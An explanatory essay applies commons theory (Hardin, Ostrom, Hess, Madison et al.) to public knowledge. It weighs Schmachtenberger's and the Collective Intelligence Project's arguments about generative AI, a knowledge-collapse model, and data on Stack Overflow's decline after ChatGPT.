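# The Epistemic Commons and Generative AI's Effect on Public Sensemaking

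## What it means to call shared knowledge a commons

The epistemic commons ("epistemic" means "relating to knowledge") is the set of spaces, norms and institutions through which a society works out together what is true, seen as a resource that everyone shares. It includes newspapers, universities, courts, encyclopedias and social media, as well as habits such as checking a claim before repeating it. The word "commons" comes from the pastures and woods that European villagers once used jointly. Economists and political scientists have spent decades developing theories of why some shared resources collapse while others last for centuries. The idea has drawn new interest with the spread of generative AI, software that produces text, images and sound on request. Companies build this software from material that people have shared online, and Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth, among others, argue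 that its output may degrade that material. Whether commons theory can help judge this worry depends on whether knowledge is the kind of resource the theory describes, which is not obvious.

### The definition and the claim about democracy

The Consilience Project's glossary entry *Epistemic Commons* uses the term for the public or private places, such as a town hall or Twitter, where people try to reach a mutual understanding of issues critical to their society. The term also includes the norms, systems and institutions that underlie those places. The Consilience Project, an online publication that the social thinker Daniel Schmachtenberger helped found, calls all of this "a public resource" that is available to everyone and shaped by everyone.

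The Consilience Project's *Democracy and the Epistemic Commons* (2021) uses this idea to argue that a democracy needs procedures that most people trust for turning raw information into accepted facts. Good decisions require an accurate picture of the world. In a monarchy or a one-party state, only the few who decide need that picture, but in a democracy the whole electorate needs it. When the procedures fail, voters choose bad policies and cannot hold anyone accountable for them. Their consent also loses its meaning, because people cannot consent to what they do not understand, and power becomes more concentrated among those who already have it.

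The evidence for this is thin. The Consilience Project points to democracies that lacked such a culture and failed, among them Weimar Germany and the Second Spanish Republic, but those states had many other problems, and the article contains no measure of how healthy an epistemic commons is. The Project also blames the American decline on propaganda, failing institutions and opaque curation by social media. The P2P Foundation's wiki page *Epistemic Commons* dates the article to 27 February 2021, well before ChatGPT. Anyone who blames generative AI for damage to the commons has to separate that damage from the damage people were already complaining about.

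The Consilience Project's glossary defines a commons in general as a collective resource in which every participant has an equal interest, such as air or culture. This definition is too loose to support any predictions, so explaining how a commons fails requires going back to the older example of cattle grazing on shared pasture.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's canals

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin published "The Tragedy of the Commons", an essay on overpopulation which argued that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." His central example was a pasture that herdsmen share. Suppose there are ten herdsmen, and one more cow earns its owner 1 unit but destroys 3 units of grazing, a loss split equally among all ten. The owner gains 1 and loses 0.3, so he comes out 0.7 ahead, while the group as a whole is 2 units worse off. The 2.7 units lost by the other nine are an externality,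 a loss that falls on people other than the one who caused it. Every herdsman has the same incentive, so they all add cows until the grass is gone.

In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) answered with cases in which people shared a resource without ruining it. Around Murcia, in Spain, some 30 irrigation communities shared scarce river water. Farmers nominated the guards who patrolled their stretch of canal. A water court heard disputes every Thursday. The communities picked its members by lot each month, and its proceedings were oral, public and cheap. Ostrom also described irrigation societies in the Philippines called *zanjeras*. In many of them, each member farmed a plot in every section of the land, from the head of the canal to its tail. In a dry year the group could leave the bottom section unwatered, and all members shared the loss equally. Officials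 were paid with the use of land at the tail end, which gave them a reason to get the water that far.

The farmers changed the gains and losses in Hardin's arithmetic by talking to one another and making rules, so none of this refutes the arithmetic itself. Ostrom later turned to knowledge with the research librarian Charlotte Hess, and their book *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (Hess and Ostrom, 2007) lists four mistakes in Hardin's story of the pasture. He described land open to all comers rather than land managed by a group, assumed that the herdsmen hardly communicate, supposed that people act only on immediate self-interest, and offered only private ownership and government control as remedies. Hardin partly conceded the first point in a later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, which applies the claim of inevitable ruin to an "unmanaged commons".

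Not every shared thing faces this problem. Economists used to sort goods mainly by whether an owner can keep people out. In 1977 Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added subtractability (also called rivalry), the degree to which one person's use leaves less for others. Together, the two properties define four kinds of good. The examples come from Hess and Ostrom.

| | Use leaves little less for others | Use leaves much less for others |
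|---|---|---|
| **Hard to keep people out** | Public goods: useful knowledge, sunsets | Common-pool resources: irrigation systems, libraries |
| **Easy to keep people out** | Toll or club goods: journal subscriptions, day-care centres | Private goods: doughnuts, personal computers |

Ostrom's work concerned common-pool resources. The specific rules varied enormously from one long-lived system to the next, and no single rule went with success. What the durable systems tended to have in common was more general, and Ostrom put it into eight design principles:

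1. The resource and the group that may use it have clear boundaries.
2. The rules fit local needs and conditions.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Outside authorities respect the group's right to make its own rules.
5. Members monitor one another's behaviour, or appoint people to do it.
6. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
7. Members can settle disputes cheaply.
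8. In larger systems, small groups sit inside bigger ones, each with its own tasks.

Even supporters of Ostrom's design principles disagree somewhat about how much to rely on them. The Ostrom Workshop, a research centre, calls them "best practices" in its *Ostrom Design Principles*. Hess and Ostrom are more careful. The principles appeared in most of the robust institutions and were missing from the failed ones, but they came from small, homogeneous systems and are "in no way prescriptive". Hess and Ostrom left it to further research to determine whether the principles hold for something as large as the knowledge commons.

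### Reading a fact does not use it up

The main difficulty with calling knowledge a commons is that useful knowledge belongs among the table's public goods, to which Hardin's tragedy does not apply. A fish that one boat catches is gone for the next boat, but a person who learns the theory of relativity leaves as much of it for everyone else, and it is hard to keep people from an idea once it is out. The civic scholar Peter Levine, who wrote a chapter for Hess and Ostrom's book, traces the point back to Thomas Jefferson, who held that whoever receives an idea takes nothing from the giver. Rufus Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, accepts that the analogy with traditional commons is worth considering but insists that the two are fundamentally different.

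Hess and Ostrom do not dispute this. They write that the common good grows as more people share useful knowledge, and that open access, which can ruin a pasture, is a benefit for information. They keep the word "commons" by defining it more broadly, as a resource that a group shares and that is subject to social dilemmas, meaning situations in which what suits each person harms the group. They also distinguish ideas, which are public goods, from the artifacts and facilities through which ideas reach people. Artifacts such as articles and databases, and facilities such as libraries and laboratories, can wear out, fill up or disappear. Paper journals survived because thousands of copies existed, but libraries that only license a digital journal depend on its publisher for continued access.

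Hess and Ostrom stress the danger of enclosure, which is nearly the opposite of overuse. To enclose a resource is to put something openly shared under an owner's control, as landowners and the state did with European common land over some 500 years. New technology can make it possible to capture resources that nobody could capture before, and Hess and Ostrom saw this happening to information through licensing, patents and longer copyright. Enclosure can therefore harm shared knowledge, even though Hardin recommended it to protect pastures.

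In *Knowledge Commons*, the legal scholars Madison, Frischmann and Strandburg (2018) adapted the theory further. Their framework, which they developed from 2010 onward and set out in the book *Governing Knowledge Commons* (2014), uses "commons" to mean the way a community governs a shared resource under its own rules and norms, rather than the resource itself. *Constructing Commons in the Cultural Environment* gives the example of the Maine lobster fishery, where the commons is the arrangement fishermen worked out for who may harvest, where, when and how much.

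Madison and colleagues assume that using knowledge does not deplete it, so they are concerned less with overuse than with two other problems. People may produce too little knowledge if others can use it without contributing, and a piece of knowledge may be worth little until several people coordinate their use of it. Their framework is a list of questions for case studies and makes no predictions. A researcher asks what the resource is and how people make it, who belongs to the community, what its goals are, who decides and by what rules, and what results. The cases so far range from open-source software to a research network on rare diseases, where patients and specialists were few and scattered.

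Wikipedia easily qualifies as a commons under this more rigorous version, since a community of editors runs it by rules that they largely write themselves. The epistemic commons as the Consilience Project defines it probably does not qualify, because no community governs the whole of public discussion. It looks more like many separate commons and private businesses that all rely on the same public.

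### What can run out

One dilemma that Madison and colleagues found in their cases is how to manage inputs that run out, such as funding, time and labour. The comparison with a fishery is useful again here, because the things people need to produce, check and believe facts are often scarce, even though the facts themselves do not run out.

Moderators' time fits the idea of a commons best. An hour spent on one doubtful post can't be spent on another, and on an open site anyone can take up that time by posting. Readers' attention is similar, although a reader can close the page. Contributors' willingness to write and correct for nothing is more like a fish stock, since it can recover if people leave it alone but can also collapse. Reading an article doesn't reduce that willingness, but cleaning up after careless strangers every evening may well do so.

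Trust in a type of source is the least tangible of these. If readers cannot tell honest restaurant reviews from paid ones, they will discount both, so each paid review uses up some of the credibility that honest reviewers built. Readers are better off when they stop believing an unreliable source, but here they also lose the ability to rely on honest reviews.

When text becomes abundant, the capacity to check it can become scarce. Suppose a forum's moderators can check 500 posts a day and people write 400, so the moderators check them all. If AI systems add another 400 a day, the total rises to 800 and 300 go unchecked.

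In general, if people and machines together write *T* posts and the moderators can check *K*, the unchecked share is zero until *T* exceeds *K*, and 1 − *K*/*T* after that. In this example it is 37.5 per cent. The first 100 AI posts only fill the moderators' spare time, but each later one takes a check away from some other post. The moderators' time therefore works like a public good until *T* exceeds *K*, when it starts to work like a common-pool resource.

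The AI posts do not have to be any worse than the human ones to cause harm. Suppose that 5 per cent of human and AI posts alike are false, and that moderators pick posts at random and remove every false one they check. Before the change, no false posts survive. Afterwards, the forum receives 40 false posts a day, of which the moderators catch about 25 and miss about 15. A reader who cannot tell which posts the moderators have checked must now trust each one a little less, including those that careful people wrote. Whoever added the extra posts bears almost none of this harm. This is Hardin's externality again, except that the harm comes from adding something to the commons rather than taking something out.

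The result depends heavily on everything else staying the same. If the moderators use AI to check 800 posts a day, the backlog disappears. If they mark the 500 posts they have checked, they still can't check every post, but readers know which ones to rely on. The forum could also limit how much each account may post. Which of these happens depends on how the forum is governed, which is the subject of the design principles.

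### Principles that travel badly

Clear boundaries are the first thing lost when a commons is global. In the Philippine federation that Ostrom examined most closely, the smallest irrigation society had 20 members and the largest 73. A global public has no membership list. Anyone can read, almost anyone can post, and one person or program can hold a thousand accounts.

Several other principles depend on that one. Graduated penalties work only if a second offence can be matched to the first, but a user who loses one account can return under another name. Monitoring worked on a canal because guards and neighbours could see who had opened a gate, whereas readers online often cannot tell who wrote a text or whether a person wrote it. In the *zanjeras*, a membership share carried a vote, a right to farm and a duty to work, so use and upkeep went together. Most people who use public knowledge have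 no particular duty to maintain it. On a commercial platform, the owner writes the rules, and a user who dislikes them can do little except leave.

McGinnis and Ostrom (1992), however, argue in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* that lessons from small groups do apply to international cooperation, because the logic of the problem is the same at both scales. Stern (2011), in *Design Principles for Global Commons*, examined global resources and the risks of emerging technologies and found that the principles carry over fairly well but need some modification. The first argument gives only limited support for extending the lessons to an anonymous public, because states that negotiate over a shared resource are few, identifiable and meet repeatedly, which makes them more like the farmers of Murcia.

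The last principle on Ostrom's list, nesting small groups inside larger ones, has the best prospects. An encyclopedia's editors or the researchers in a scientific field can know their members, watch one another's work and penalise cheats, even if the public cannot. But nesting also needs a body at the upper level to coordinate the groups. The Philippine federation brought together nine self-governing *zanjeras* to rebuild a shared dam, which the river destroyed three or four times in some years. It is hard to name a body that would organise the same kind of repair for the trust that encyclopedias, newspapers and universities all depend on.

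## Schmachtenberger's and the Collective Intelligence Project's arguments

Daniel Schmachtenberger argues that nobody repairs this shared trust because almost everyone gains a little by wearing it down. He made the argument in *War on Sensemaking*, a film that the online channel Rebel Wisdom released in August 2019. "Sensemaking" means interpreting information to understand a situation and decide what to do. Schmachtenberger recalls looking for sources he could rely on without checking everything himself. He gave up on the news, turned to scientific journals and was disappointed again. Meanwhile, he says, technology makes human decisions more consequential, so people are "running increasingly fast through the woods increasingly blind".

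### How information goes wrong

Schmachtenberger wants information to be truthful, true and representative. A statement is truthful if the speaker believes it, true if it matches a reality that others can check, and representative if it leaves the listener with a fair picture of the whole. Someone who honestly passes on a mistake is truthful but wrong. He uses drug trials as an example of unrepresentative information. A drug company can patent a synthetic molecule but not a natural one, so the money for large clinical trials goes to synthetic ones. Every trial may be honest and correct, yet anyone who simply counts the favourable trials will conclude that synthetic drugs work better, even though the count mostly reflects who could afford a trial. Representativeness is the most useful of his distinctions because a fact-checker who takes statements one at a time would never catch this problem.

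Schmachtenberger traces untruthfulness to diverging interests. A rabbit in a field reveals information about itself without meaning to, but a speaker can choose what to signal, so the listener has to consider what the speaker wants. A seller, for example, wants customers to think the product is the best whether or not it is. A company also has an advantage over its customers, because it can employ a whole team to test advertisements on people who barely notice them.

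Competitors can gain by withholding information or spreading disinformation. A laboratory with a breakthrough in cancer research may keep it from other laboratories because its investors need a patent. A poker player bluffs, and an army misleads the enemy about where it will attack. Schmachtenberger finds the same behaviour among those who are supposed to be on the same side, such as two intelligence agencies competing for the same budget or two agents competing for the same promotion.

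Some distortion is well meant, as when a writer endorses a friend's book despite thinking it wrong, and strangers who trust the writer believe the praise. Schmachtenberger calls this pollution of the "information ecology", his term for all the information that reaches people from advertisers, governments, media and friends. The person who distorts information benefits, while everyone who relies on it shares the harm. This is the same externality as in Hardin's pasture, except that practically everyone is a polluter.

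### Rivals who have reason to be honest

All this shows that people have motives to distort information, but not that distortion has grown. Schmachtenberger himself says that deception in war is as old as Sun Tzu. He argues that technology has made distortion grow. Some caterpillars have a false head on the tail that fools birds, but birds get better at spotting the trick as the caterpillars' disguise improves. People, he argues, can now create distortions far faster than evolution does, and some people can do so far faster than others. He may be right, but he doesn't measure how fast people deceive or how fast they detect deception, and the internet has also made claims much quicker to check.

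Schmachtenberger offers one figure, that roughly half the articles in famous medical journals are mostly inaccurate, and compares this to a coin toss. He cites no study, and the comparison fails even if the figure is right. Suppose one in ten of the hypotheses scientists test is true, and half of those that get published are true. Knowing that a hypothesis was published would then raise the chance that it is true from 10% to 50%, while a coin toss would leave it at 10%.

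Lying also isn't always profitable when interests diverge. Suppose a false claim earns a seller 10, buyers find out one time in five, and discovery costs the seller 100 in later sales. The expected loss is 20, so a purely selfish seller stays honest. If buyers find out only one time in twenty, the expected loss falls to 5 and the lie is profitable. Someone posting from a throwaway account has no later sales to lose and can lie freely. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the misinformation researchers Simon and Altay (2025) think that most news sources are in the honest seller's position, because they would lose their audience if competitors caught them using AI to mislead people.

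On this view, detection and penalties need fixing. Schmachtenberger's remedy in 2019 was far more ambitious. He argued that only a "post game theoretic world", in which people no longer gain at one another's expense, would remove the incentive to deceive, and he thought no economic system yet tried, including communism and socialism, would achieve this. Until then, he advised people to form small groups committed to not lying or withholding information, and to think of their own small lies as litter thrown from a car.

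Ostrom's irrigation communities are a strong counterexample. Farmers near Murcia remained rivals for scarce water, but guards and a weekly court deterred cheating. Schmachtenberger could reply that those farmers knew one another and the users of a global platform do not. That is a serious problem, but it is one of monitoring and identity, which is much easier to solve than rivalry itself.

His advice not to assume that anyone is being truthful would also make people doubt more true news. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay, covering more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news and that their main error is already doubting true news. In Rebel Wisdom's *War on Sensemaking II*, Schmachtenberger complained of a related problem among his own viewers, some of whom had used his account of propaganda as a weapon by deciding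 that all the fake news came from the other side. He now urged people to follow serious thinkers they disagreed with until they could see why others found them compelling.

### AI as an accelerant

AI already appeared in the 2019 film as the software Facebook uses to work out what will keep each user scrolling. Generative AI can also write the material users scroll through. Schmachtenberger and Hagens (2023) discussed these newer systems in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, a May episode of Nate Hagens's podcast, though most of the conversation concerns the environment. "Superorganism" is Hagens's name for a world economy that organises itself around profit and growth with nobody in charge.

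Schmachtenberger defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. He says on the podcast The Great Simplification that people and organisations pursue narrow goals, which benefit a few people on a few measures but cause harm elsewhere. AI makes them all better at pursuing such goals. It can improve drones, medicines, marketing and propaganda, whereas a nuclear weapon doesn't help its owner design a drug. He therefore calls AI "an accelerant" of the world's existing crises rather than an additional crisis, although he counts a fully autonomous AI with its own goals as a separate danger.

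For public knowledge, this means that everyone with a motive to distort gets a better tool, and so do journalists, moderators and fact-checkers. One can predict more activity on both sides from this argument, but not which side gains more.

In July 2024, Schmachtenberger told The Great Simplification (2024) that ideas spread because somebody has the marketing budget to push them, not because they are good, and that environmentalists worried about AI have far less money than the industry. He also argued that when harm could be irreversible, developers should have to prove safety beforehand, and cited leaded petrol as a case where the law acted far too late. Lead can be measured in the blood, but it is much harder to say what a company would have to measure to prove that a chatbot is safe for public knowledge.

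His remedy, at least, had moved closer to Ostrom's by 2023. He described agreements as a way out of destructive races and gave the Sabbath as an example. If some people work seven days a week, they get ahead and everyone else has to follow, but a rule that binds everybody lets them all rest. Schmachtenberger thinks such agreements work within a country, where the state can enforce them, but are very hard between countries, where each side may suspect the other of cheating. In the long run he wants a third path between markets and central control by an AI, in which computers help large groups decide things together under checks and balances. He mentions digital identity and cryptographic records of where information came from as possible parts. Those would help with the boundaries and monitoring that a global commons lacks, though he leaves open who would run them.

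### What AI puts into the digital commons

Rebel Wisdom's *War on Sensemaking V* introduced the Consilience Project as a way to fix the problems the earlier films described. Schmachtenberger works on its strategy, but the project attributes all its articles to the team collectively, according to its *About the Project*. One of these articles, on why a democracy needs an epistemic commons, connects his thinking to the best-known paper on generative AI and shared knowledge.

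Huang and Siddarth (2023), in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, quote the article's central claim to show what is at stake. They wrote for the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that looks for ways to involve the public in decisions about AI. Their subject, the "digital commons", is narrower than the epistemic commons. They use the term for openly shared online information, such as Wikipedia, public code, Reddit and the *Guardian*, and for the cables, standards bodies and open-source software that support it. They list seven risks from generative AI, four of which directly concern this commons.

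The most familiar problem is low-quality data. AI systems write faster than people, and their mistakes are often subtle. Huang and Siddarth point to Galactica, a science model that Meta withdrew soon after release because it produced plausible falsehoods. Such errors can also feed back into later models. Bots had written most of the Cebuano and Swedish Wikipedias before chatbots became popular, and researchers who mistook those pages for good human writing trained worse models on them. Huang and Siddarth suggest that the web might stop being usable for standard training methods after a certain point, much as standard radiocarbon dating methods fail on samples from after a certain date.

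They also fear for self-determination and democracy. Propagandists could use AI to tailor persuasion to each person, and opponents could dismiss a genuine popular movement as machine-made. Small teams inside companies decide what a model will refuse to discuss, and Galactica's filters blocked legitimate research on race and AIDS. Homogenised content, another of the four, can arise without a bad actor. If millions of people write with the same few models, their texts may come to share the same opinions and blind spots.

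The remaining risk to the commons is that people stop contributing. Someone who gets an answer from a chatbot may never visit the Wikipedia page or Reddit thread it came from, and so may never become an editor or post a reply. Researchers use the term "paradox of reuse" for when a source loses visitors and contributors because other products reuse its content. Artists and programmers may also keep work private because they fear being replaced or get no credit, and some may move to closed platforms, a form of enclosure. Huang and Siddarth acknowledge that AI could instead increase contributions by helping more people create things.

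The other three risks are economic concentration, insecure work and automation, and unpredictable behaviour by highly capable systems. Concentration and automation matter to the commons mainly because they raise the question of what companies owe the people whose work they used.

Huang and Siddarth show how the commons could deteriorate even if everybody behaved well, whereas Schmachtenberger's argument depends on rivalry. A blogger who publishes a chatbot's mistake in good faith is truthful, in Schmachtenberger's terms, but what the blogger says isn't true. A thousand accurate articles that all omit the same facts are true but unrepresentative.

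They offered these as risks to investigate, and said that researchers had studied very few of them for generative AI and none extensively. Part of their case is also dated, because the models they described sometimes failed to understand a negation and today's are far better. Better models make fewer crude errors, which should reduce the worry about low-quality data, at least per page. But they are also better substitutes for visiting the original source, so the worry about contributors should grow.

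### Value taken and not returned

Huang and Siddarth also object that the profits from a model may go mostly to its owner, although much of its value comes from the commons. Companies build models from painstakingly edited encyclopedia pages, books and billions of Reddit comments. They also use readers' judgements. For example, the builders of WebText, a training set behind early GPT models, used Reddit users' scores to choose which pages to include. Huang and Siddarth acknowledge that users benefit too and that some of them are contributors, and they consider it an open question whether anyone deserves direct compensation.

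This argument combines a complaint about fairness with one about the upkeep of the commons. A company that profits from an encyclopedia article may treat the article's editors unfairly without changing the article for other readers. Failing to return value harms the commons only if the editors then write less, or if the site loses the visitors and donations that keep it going. Huang and Siddarth's proposals, which include industry consortia and a governance stake for people who supply data, address both complaints.

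Their use of the word "commons" is less careful. They define commons as resources that are both "rival" and hard to keep people out of, and therefore vulnerable to Hardin's tragedy of the commons. Shortly afterwards, they praise the shared benefits of "non-rivalrous digital goods". A good can't be both rival and non-rival, and information is not rival.

Most of the argument still holds, because little of it concerns overuse. Huang and Siddarth list threats taken from earlier work on digital commons: undersupply, pollution, inadequate law, and material that is poor or hard to find. All of these can harm a good that isn't rival. Breathing clean air doesn't use it up, for instance, but smoke still spoils it. Rivalry does apply to the scarce resources that the information depends on, such as moderators' hours.

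But the slip matters when choosing a remedy. Grass grows back when a village keeps cattle off a pasture, but Wikipedia's articles would not improve just because AI companies were kept out. A ban would help only if it brought back readers and editors or made the companies pay for upkeep.

### When few people want falsehoods

The most substantial objection to the pollution argument is that the supply of misinformation was never what limited its effect. *Don't Panic (Yet)* is about elections in democracies, but its reasoning applies more widely. Even if people used AI only to produce misinformation, as Simon and Altay grant for the sake of argument, the material would still have to reach people and persuade them. Attention is limited, and most people get their news from a few sources they trust. Those who consume a lot of misinformation tend to seek it out because it suits their politics or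 identity, and they already have plenty. Someone who wants ten false stories a week and has ten thousand to choose from won't read more because the supply has grown to a million.

Simon and Altay argue that better fakes also do little to change this. A real photograph with a false caption already convinces people who want to believe it. The source of a video matters more than its quality, so a shaky phone video that the BBC has shared will have more influence than a perfect one from a stranger.

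One reply, from Schmachtenberger's framework, is that suppliers create demand. He holds that platforms and advertisers manufacture desires and stir up emotions for profit, so the limited appetite for falsehood today is no guide to future demand. The advertising evidence that Simon and Altay collect counts against a strong version of this claim. On average, firms that spend 1 per cent more on advertising sell only about 0.1 per cent more. In one American field experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect. Neither result rules out that what people want to read could change slowly over many years, which would be very hard to detect in an eight-month experiment.

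Events so far support Simon and Altay, who find that the AI disaster predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that generative AI did no widespread catastrophic damage that year but warn that this "should not be mistaken for stability". Their warning is a fair caution against extrapolating from one year, but it isn't evidence of harm.

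A better reply starts from the exceptions Simon and Altay allow. They accept that AI content could have more influence on topics where little else exists to read, and that flooding is a concern when people are very unsure whom to trust or can't control what they see. A chatbot's answer to an obscure question may meet several of these conditions at once. The person asking wants the truth, so weak demand for falsehood doesn't protect them. Simon and Altay treat the shift to finding information through chatbots as a separate issue. The 2024 survey they cite found only 7 per cent using generative AI for political news, but that is little evidence of how many use it for medical, legal or technical questions.

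The objection also doesn't account for harms that involve no reader. In the earlier example of a forum, each extra post took up moderators' time whether or not anyone wanted to read it. An AI developer can also train a model on pages that no human has ever opened. The objection hardly addresses the risk to contributors either. The readers Simon and Altay describe are safe because they return to a few trusted sources, but somebody has to keep those sources going. If chatbots draw away the visitors, income and volunteers that support them, this protection weakens even if nobody asks for false stories. Counts of visits, edits and posts can show whether that is happening, and the decline of the programming site Stack Overflow is the most studied case.

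## What models and platform data show about public knowledge

When a programmer stops answering questions on Stack Overflow, the next person with the same bug may not find a public answer. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which such losses can lead to more. Under some conditions, a community's shared knowledge dwindles to nothing while everyone still gets excellent personal advice, an outcome the three MIT researchers call knowledge collapse. The work is purely theoretical, so it explains how a collapse could happen but provides no evidence on whether one has begun.

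### How good advice thins out shared knowledge

In the model, general knowledge, such as an understanding of how a disease works, belongs to a whole community. Context-specific knowledge concerns one person's situation, such as a patient's symptoms. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that context-specific knowledge is useless by itself, because a doctor who sees the symptoms but understands nothing about disease can't treat anyone.

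Learning produces both private and public signals. A doctor who works through a hard case finds out what is wrong with the patient (a private signal) and adds a little to what doctors in general know (a public signal). The doctor's reward comes from treating the patient, and the addition is such a tiny part of general knowledge that the doctor ignores it when deciding how hard to work. Because the addition also helps many other people, it is an externality like the damage to Hardin's pasture, but a beneficial one.

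Now suppose an AI system gives everyone accurate advice about their own case:

1. The advice replaces much of the private signal, so extra effort gains each person less.
2. People put in less effort, which is a sensible choice for each of them.
3. The community receives fewer public signals.
4. The world keeps changing, so old general knowledge goes out of date faster than people replace it.
5. With less general knowledge, context-specific knowledge is worth less too, and effort falls again.

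The stock of general knowledge, *X*, is the precision of the community's best estimate of the truth, meaning one divided by the variance of its error. It follows this rule:

1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + *cE*) + *s*

Here *E* is the community's total effort, *c* is the public information each unit of effort yields, and *s* is how much the world shifts between periods.

A simpler equation makes the arithmetic easier to follow, though neither it nor its numbers come from the paper:

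*G*(next) = (1 − *d*)*G* + *b·k·G*

*G* is general knowledge, *d* is the share that goes out of date each period, *k* is effort per unit of existing knowledge, and *b* is the public knowledge each unit of effort produces. If *d* and *b* are both 0.1 and *k* is 1, the community loses 10 per cent of its knowledge each period and replaces all of it, so *G* stays constant. If AI lowers *k* to 0.8, the community replaces only 8 per cent, and *G* halves in about 34 periods. With *k* still at 0.8, a better forum that raised *b* to 0.125 would stop the decline.

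This linear version has no tipping point, because *G* shrinks by the same percentage whether it is large or small. In the full model, effort depends on how much general knowledge already exists, which can create a tipping point.

### When a decline becomes a collapse

Whether it does depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how sharply people cut back when additional effort benefits them less. At an elasticity of 4, halving the benefit of additional effort reduces effort to a sixteenth of its previous level.

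An elasticity of 4 is also the critical value in the model. An estimate that is already imprecise loses little precision as the world changes, so a very small stock of knowledge takes little effort to maintain. If the stock falls to a tenth, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a hundredth. With an elasticity of 2, the effort people actually make falls only to a tenth, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, their effort falls to a thousandth, which is too little, and the remaining knowledge is gradually lost.

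Below 4, more accurate AI shrinks general knowledge but does not cause a collapse at any finite accuracy. Above 4, a community that starts with enough knowledge can keep it, while one that starts below a tipping point loses it all. More accurate AI raises the tipping point and lowers the level of knowledge that a community above it can sustain. At a certain accuracy the two levels meet, and beyond it every community collapses, however much it knew at the start.

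The model's equations also imply that faster change in the world lowers this critical accuracy, since people must learn more just to keep up. In their critique of the model, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) state the reverse for their simplified version. But they also write that slow decay leaves no meaningful risk of collapse, which agrees with the original model.

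### Why more accurate AI can leave people worse off

Suppose a decision succeeds only if a person gets both the general and the specific part right. Without AI, people get the general part right 90 per cent of the time and the specific part 60 per cent, so they succeed 54 per cent of the time. AI raises the specific part to 95 per cent, and success rises to 85.5 per cent. If people then learn so much less that their successors get the general part right only 50 per cent of the time, success falls to 47.5 per cent. That is lower than before AI, although the successors save some effort.

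Further improvements in AI can't make up for this, because advice that is right 95 per cent of the time has little room to improve. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition on what people already know about their own situation, long-run welfare rises with the accuracy of AI advice up to a point, then falls. They therefore consider a temporary ban on personalised AI advice to rebuild general knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi reply that no developer wants to make its own product worse and that a general cap would need international agreement, though individual professions could set their own limits.

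Better pooling of what people learn has no such drawback in the model. When a forum or search engine carries one person's discovery to more people, the same effort adds more to general knowledge, and the larger stock of knowledge makes further learning more worthwhile. But pooling offers only limited protection. Very large communities must roughly square their size to withstand AI that is twice as accurate, for example by growing from a thousand people to a million.

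*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that trains on people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. In the model, replacing several specialised systems with a single global one makes people worse at learning about at least one thing they need to know.

### The fall of Stack Overflow

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) provides the best evidence that people share less knowledge when AI can answer their questions. It compares Stack Overflow with four similar sites before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Users of two of these sites, the Russian version of Stack Overflow and the Chinese programming site Segmentfault, had trouble getting access to ChatGPT. The other two sites covered university and research mathematics, which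 the free version of ChatGPT handled poorly at the time.

Within six months, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to the comparison sites. The researchers treat this as a lower bound, since ChatGPT probably drew some people away from those sites too. Posts received about the same votes as before, and experts cut back about as much as beginners, so ChatGPT was replacing good questions and answers along with trivial ones. Posting tended to fall more for the most widely used programming languages, on which ChatGPT had the most training material, as one would expect if ChatGPT caused the decline.

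Their data stop in May 2023, but the site's public database, the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, continues the series.

| Month | New questions (rounded) |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,000 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT came out | 109,000 |
| December 2024 | 18,000 |
| December 2025 | 3,000 to 4,000 |
| September 2026 | 1,000 |

Press reports disagree on how many questions were posted to Stack Overflow in December 2025. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives 3,314, Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives 3,862, and Cornelißen's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives 4,166. The database leaves out deleted questions, but deletions would make later counts lower, so they don't explain why Cornelißen's count, the latest, is the highest. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) gives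 a figure of "about 300" a month, which probably covers only the first days of January. These differences matter little compared with a fall of more than 99 per cent.

It is harder to say how much of that fall is due to AI, because the decline began years before ChatGPT. PPC Land's yearly totals drop from 2.18 million questions in 2016 to 1.34 million in 2022, or about 8 per cent a year, then by 41 per cent in 2023, 49 per cent in 2024 and 73 per cent in 2025. If the decline had continued at 8 per cent a year, people would have asked about a million questions in 2025 instead of 109,000.

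AI may not account for the whole gap. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* points to a moderators' strike in 2023 and changes in the site's policy on AI content. Many users blame moderators for closing beginners' questions and treating beginners rudely. Those complaints predate ChatGPT, so they can't explain the timing alone, but once ChatGPT was available, people who had put up with the rudeness could leave. People also have less reason to ask questions on a site where fewer people answer, so an early loss of users to AI can lead to further losses.

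The missing questions may also have moved somewhere private. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers could be reasoning as much as ever in chats and company wikis that no public count includes. That doesn't help someone searching the web for an answer, but it affects which remedies could work. A better tool or a small reward could get people sharing again if they still solve problems and merely keep the solutions to themselves, but not if they have stopped learning.

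Stack Overflow's head of community says people who talk of the site's demise are confusing a change in how people get knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). The archive of some 24 million questions is still there, but with almost nothing new coming in, it will become less useful as programming languages change.

### Wikipedia and the paradox of reuse

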